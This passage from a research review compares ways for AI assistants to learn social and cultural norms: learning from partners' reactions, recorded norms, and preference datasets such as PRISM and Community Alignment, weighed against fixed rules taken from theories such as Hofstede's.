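2. They talk for up to four turns. The partner won't agree to the meeting unless the learner follows the norm.
3. The larger model, now acting as a judge without the partner's instructions, gives the learner a reputation score of −1, 0 or 1.
4. The learner reviews the conversation and its change in reputation, then writes down a rule, such as "Always present business cards with both hands".
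5. Before the next conversation, the system finds the two most similar earlier ones and adds their rules to the learner's prompt.

This memory improved the average reputation of all six models. The best, Gemma4-E4B, rose from 0.13 to 0.34, and from −0.05 to 0.23 with Japanese partners. Most of the learning happened after the first attempt. A different memory, which the learner updated after every turn, made the two Llama models worse, perhaps because it picked up too much noise.

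These gains are larger than the models would get in a new situation, because one of the two retrieved conversations was always an earlier attempt at the same scenario. In scenarios the learner had never seen, Gemma4-E4B improved by 0.12 and Qwen3-8B, the only other model tested this way, by 0.06.

The partners are a bigger limitation. Liu and colleagues took their norms from existing collections and wrote them into the scenarios, so the learner was recovering entries from a list. Real Japanese business partners disagree about how much business cards matter, and they don't give scores. Reviewers from the five cultures judged 90 of 100 sampled scenarios free of stereotyping. Most of the problems concerned the roles of Japanese women, and a learner that adapted perfectly to the partners in the stereotyped scenarios would have learned the stereotype.

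A smaller test, of 15 scenarios with invented norms, is better evidence of learning because the models can't have learned those norms in training. One norm required respect for children instead of seniors in all situations. In this test, memory raised Gemma4-E4B's reputation from −0.42 to −0.03.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) made the reaction less informative. Two agents share a pointless rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", and a newcomer wants their help with difficult exam questions. If the newcomer breaks the rule, they reply only "No response." A newcomer that only remembered earlier conversations almost never learned the rule, even with a leading model. Adding a separate normative module to edit the newcomer's messages helped considerably, but its success varied with the type of rule and the underlying model.

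The researchers then gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomer often copied these too. In one case, the rule was to include a certain symbol, but the module inferred that every response also needed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". Next, they limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents wasteful habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside, but most of the models kept copying and didn't have enough words left to both follow the rule and give the answer. With the strongest model, accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half.

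An office assistant could make the same mistake. If everyone on the team reports errors in the first line and one accountant also writes entirely in lower case, the assistant might adopt both habits. It might also mistake a busy user's silence for disapproval. But real office rules usually have a purpose, which may make them easier to tell from quirks than "brimble" was.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to learn norms from experience anyway. In this theory, people mostly act by completing a pattern, much as a language model predicts the next word. They work out what someone like them does in a situation like this, rather than calculating which action would benefit them. The theory is meant to explain why norms depend on context, are largely arbitrary, work automatically, change quickly and rest on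 social sanctions. It separates explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit ones, such as how far apart to stand in conversation. If the theory is right, a written list will miss many of the norms that guide behaviour. But completing patterns doesn't by itself separate a rule from a quirk, and Wynn's agents failed to tell them apart even when their modules took sanctions into account. Language models may therefore be a poorer model of human norm learning than the theory assumes.

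Reactions also reflect who has power. If colleagues ignore a woman's plainly worded corrections but thank a man for his, an assistant that learns from their replies will learn to soften her corrections.

### Norms stated by the people concerned

Asking people avoids some of this guesswork, but somebody has to choose whom to ask and what to ask them. Two large datasets record which chatbot answers people prefer. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let participants choose their own topics and rate the answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, created a larger dataset called Community Alignment:

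| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603 in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People who judged the same prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Typical number of conversations per person | 6 | 26 |

PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, but they all spoke English and were recruited through one online site, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Community Alignment covers five countries in much more depth, but nobody in Japan or anywhere in Africa took part.

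Both datasets keep each person's choices separate, so a developer can see disagreement, but combining the choices to train a model can hide it. Suppose ten people rate two versions of the message about the missing quarter from 1 to 100. Six give the gentle version 60 and the plain one 50, while the other four give the gentle version 10 and the plain one 90. The gentle version wins a majority vote by six to four, but the plain one has the higher average rating, 66 against 40. A developer could average the ratings that Kirk and colleagues collected, although the researchers warn that one person's 60 may not mean the same as another's. Either method would hide the most useful finding, that the assistant should offer both versions.

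People can also only choose from what they see, so if every version of the message opens with an apology, nobody can show that they would prefer a message without one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how often this happens by surveying 15,000 people in the same five countries and giving the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers matched the values of only 41 per cent of people. The researchers found that asking one model for four answers with "diverse values" produced a much wider choice than sampling from all 21 models separately, and Community Alignment uses this approach.

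Disagreement is normal in smaller groups too. *CommunityBench* (2026) contains 12,149 questions from 6,919 communities, with about four possible answers each. Its measure of disagreement averages 1.54, where 0 means everyone agreed and 2 means they split evenly among four answers. PRISM's participants also disagreed about how important it is for an AI to share their values. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated it 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

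Choosing between answers is a limited form of participation. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) notes that rating answers on several scales doesn't count as participatory if researchers chose the scales. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues had people help write the criteria. They held workshops with blind and partially sighted people in Britain and with residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu, on how AI images should show objects such as a guide cane or a snake boat. The researchers treated participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives of everyone in the group. This is sensible, but it means that a developer can't present the criteria as "what Kerala wants". The research team, some of whom belonged to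 these communities, also chose the objects.

In India, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, asked five health organisations what people need from a chatbot, then paid 15 speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam to write questions. One question, which no country score would have suggested, was whether eating papaya leaves really helps against dengue fever, as some people say. But the 15 writers were aged 19 to 36, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly, so they are unlikely to know all the worries of an older villager who has never used one.

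Replacing human judges with automated ones would save money but lose much of what the humans contribute. Two language models' scores for the answers to these questions correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human scores. This is partly because the models gave nearly every answer a high score, which leaves little variation to correlate.

Asking a community about its norms also creates obligations towards it. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) criticises projects that treat a language as raw material and give its speakers little recognition or money, and little influence over the resulting models. The paper describes licences that let communities keep ownership of their data and decide how others use it.

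### Where theory comes back in

These approaches still rely partly on theory. Norm-RAG's headings include the power relationship between speakers and wording such as hedges, and its norm types include requests, criticism and thanks. Most of these also appear in Brown and Levinson's politeness theory. Liu and colleagues assume in their learning loop that a norm is something people enforce, so the loop can miss a courtesy that people appreciate but don't demand.

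In the survey behind Community Alignment, theory determined which answers people could choose. The researchers wrote the answers to differ along four scales. Two came from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, one contrasted views of gender roles, and one was Hofstede's scale of individualism. Someone who preferred an answer because it was shorter or funnier would still have been placed on one of these scales.

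That criticism is fair, but the survey still isn't equivalent to a fixed rule. The researchers used Inglehart and Welzel's scales to show that existing data missed even broad, well-known differences, and they say the scales don't cover all human values. In the dataset, people explained their choice in 44 per cent of comparisons, so a reader can discover reasons that fall outside the scales. Nobody can collect or compare norms without some categories, but it matters whether the people concerned can show that a category is wrong. A user in Japan can't do that when a module simply looks up the number 54.

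Nationality is the hardest category to remove. Cheng and colleagues use country as a practical stand-in for culture, *NORMCRAFT* starts from norms listed by country, and Liu and colleagues give every simulated partner a national culture. All three could use smaller groups, such as a profession or a single office, if someone collected the data.

### How they compare with fixed rules

| | Fixed rule from a theory | Recorded norms | Norms learned from reactions | Norms people state |
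|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability | Easy to read, but the link from score to behaviour is often a guess | Good if each entry names its source | Good only if the system writes its rules down | Good for the data, poor once they have trained a model |
| Coverage | Many countries, little detail | Many countries, few norms each | Only situations the system has met | Only people and questions included |
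| Cost | Very low | Moderate, with regular updates | Many interactions, including mistakes | High |
| Correction | The developer has to change the rule | Anyone with access can edit an entry | Automatic, but possibly in the wrong direction | A new round of questions |
| Power over minorities | Applies the national average to them | Favours whoever wrote the entries | Favours whoever can punish or ignore others | Depends on who takes part and how developers combine answers |

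An advantage of fixed rules is that a reviewer can read one, such as "soften criticism if power distance is above 50", in a few seconds and object to it. A model trained on 233,319 comparisons may treat users better, but nobody can identify the comparison that made it apologise. Learned norms fall between the two in this respect. The business-card rule is a readable sentence, and a user could delete it if the system showed it to them.

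Developers use Hofstede partly because his table of country scores is free. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, or nearly £16,000 in total, not counting research staff. Community Alignment paid $28 to $90 an hour. But an assistant that only checks business documents doesn't need data on global opinion about religion or politics. Its developer could show a few hundred users in each market two or three ways of reporting an error and ask which they prefer. This would cost far less than either dataset and measure the relevant preferences more directly.

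Letting people state their own norms gives minorities the best chance of being heard, but they can still be outvoted. If nine members of the accounting team want gentle corrections and the tenth has asked for plain ones, the assistant can correct gently in messages to the whole group and still tell the tenth member, "The total on page 4 leaves out the fourth quarter."
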